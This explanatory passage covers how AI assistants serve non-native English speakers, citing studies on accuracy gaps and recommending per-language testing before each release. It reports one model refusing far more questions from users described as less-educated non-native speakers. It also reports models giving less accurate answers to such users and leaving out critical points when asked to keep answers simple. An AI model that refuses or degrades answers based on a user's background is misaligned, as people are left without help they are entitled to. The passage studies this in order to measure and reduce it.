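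The delay depends on when a Hindi speaker is on duty, and a slow handover means that users writing in Hindi wait longer for help instead of getting less accurate answers. If nobody on staff speaks Hindi, the colleague has to rely on machine translation, which can mistranslate the same part name again.

### Asking users to write in English

The cheapest remedy for the operator is to ask everyone to write in English. How much this helps users who can do so depends on the language they would otherwise use and on the model.

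*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on engineering questions in Persian and English. The differences in score ranged from 0.2 points in favour of Persian to 2.5 in favour of English, so switching to English would have helped little, although a gap of up to 6 points is still possible for Grok 4. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three models in 12 languages, and none of them did best in English. The Yoruba speakers in the Nigerian example would gain more from switching.

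People who write in their second language may also get worse answers than native speakers. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues collected more than 12,000 English prompts from 124 people for *Native Design Bias* (2024). On tasks with an objectively right answer, models were at most about a point or two more accurate for native speakers. GPT-4o, for example, scored 94% for native speakers and 93% for the others. When the researchers correctly told the models who was a native speaker, all five models did significantly better for native speakers.

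In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested how information about the user affects models' answers. The team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented the study at a conference in January 2026, according to MIT News' *Study*. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and SciQ, which covers school science. The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country, while the questions stayed the same.

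On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for users described as non-native speakers than when no biography was given. On SciQ, the evidence was weaker and limited to Claude and Llama. Accuracy dropped most for users described as both non-native speakers and less educated. Claude refused 10.9% of these users' questions, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The combination mattered, because Claude refused only 3.8% of questions from highly educated non-native speakers and 3.0% from less educated Americans. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone, and Llama refused about 2% either way.

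The strongest evidence comes from biographies that differed only in country and education. On SciQ, Claude got 91.7% of questions right for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. But some of the other biographies were caricatures, such as a Russian villager who writes "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" Llama's SciQ score also fell from 88.7% to 67.4% for one highly educated American, so some of Llama's losses had nothing to do with poor English.

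These are 2024 models, and newer tests have had mixed results. In November 2026, Cahyono (*Remembered as Brief*) gave five models everyday questions with important safety or money implications. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of answers missing a critical point rose by 8 percentage points when a stored note identified the user as speaking English as a second language. The other four showed no clear change. This test measured omissions, not accuracy, and didn't repeat the MIT experiment.

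Someone reading in a second language might well ask for simple English, but doing so was riskier. When the user added "Please keep it simple", the share of answers missing a critical point rose from 4% to 26% for GPT-6 Luna, from 4% to 13% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 16% to 51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

One repair is to have the model first list what the user must know, then write a simple answer that includes it. In a harder version of the test, this lowered the omission rate from 26% to 17% for Luna and from 23% to 10% for Haiku, though both still left out more than they normally did.

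In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) varied the quality of the English itself. They had a model translate Chinese users' requests for help with writing into English at different levels of fluency, then gave these prompts to 34 open models. When one aspect of a prompt's English, such as spelling or vocabulary, scored one point higher on a four-point scale, the response scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. The effect is small but can add up over several aspects. Some of it may come from details missing from the weaker prompts, because one aspect was how fully the prompt developed its ideas. The study used writing tasks, so it doesn't show that a technician with imperfect English would get the wrong service interval.

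An operator can reasonably suggest English to bilingual users if its own test shows a benefit. That test should include questions written by people who use English as a second language, with their own spelling and phrasing.

### Testing every release

A repair can help one language and harm another, as query translation did with Thai and German. The operator should therefore repeat the same test in every language after any change to the model, search index, instructions, translator or glossary:

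1. Keep a fixed set of parallel questions, along with questions from native speakers. Hold back a second set that the engineers never see, because repeated adjustments may fit the first set too closely.
2. Record the version of every component. Run the test on a schedule too, since a provider may update a hosted model without notice.
3. Compare the old and new answers to the same questions. If a repair fixes 40 of 400 Hindi answers and breaks 12, accuracy rises by 7 points, but someone should read the 12 in case they are all about pressure.
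4. Release the change in a language only if it meets the minimum accuracy and maximum gap set in advance. Otherwise, keep the old version there or hand questions over to a person.

After release, the operator should track coverage, handovers, waiting times and complaints by language. Languages with fewer questions need longer measurement periods. With 2,000 Hindi questions a year, a monthly coverage figure of 90% is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way, so a real drop to 87% could easily go unnoticed. Quarterly figures would reduce the uncertainty to about 2.6 points. With 100,000 English questions a year, the monthly uncertainty is only about 0.6 points.

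A lack of complaints is weak evidence that answers are accurate. Users may not know that an answer was wrong, or the complaint form may exist only in English. A bilingual reviewer should check a random sample of real answers each month, including those that nobody complained about.

For each language, the operator should publish accuracy and coverage, the uncertainty in both, the number of test questions, the test date and the version tested. It should list untested languages as untested, and show people who write in them a notice in their own language before they rely on an answer. For Santali, the notice might state that nobody has tested the assistant's answers in that language and link to the manual page the assistant used.
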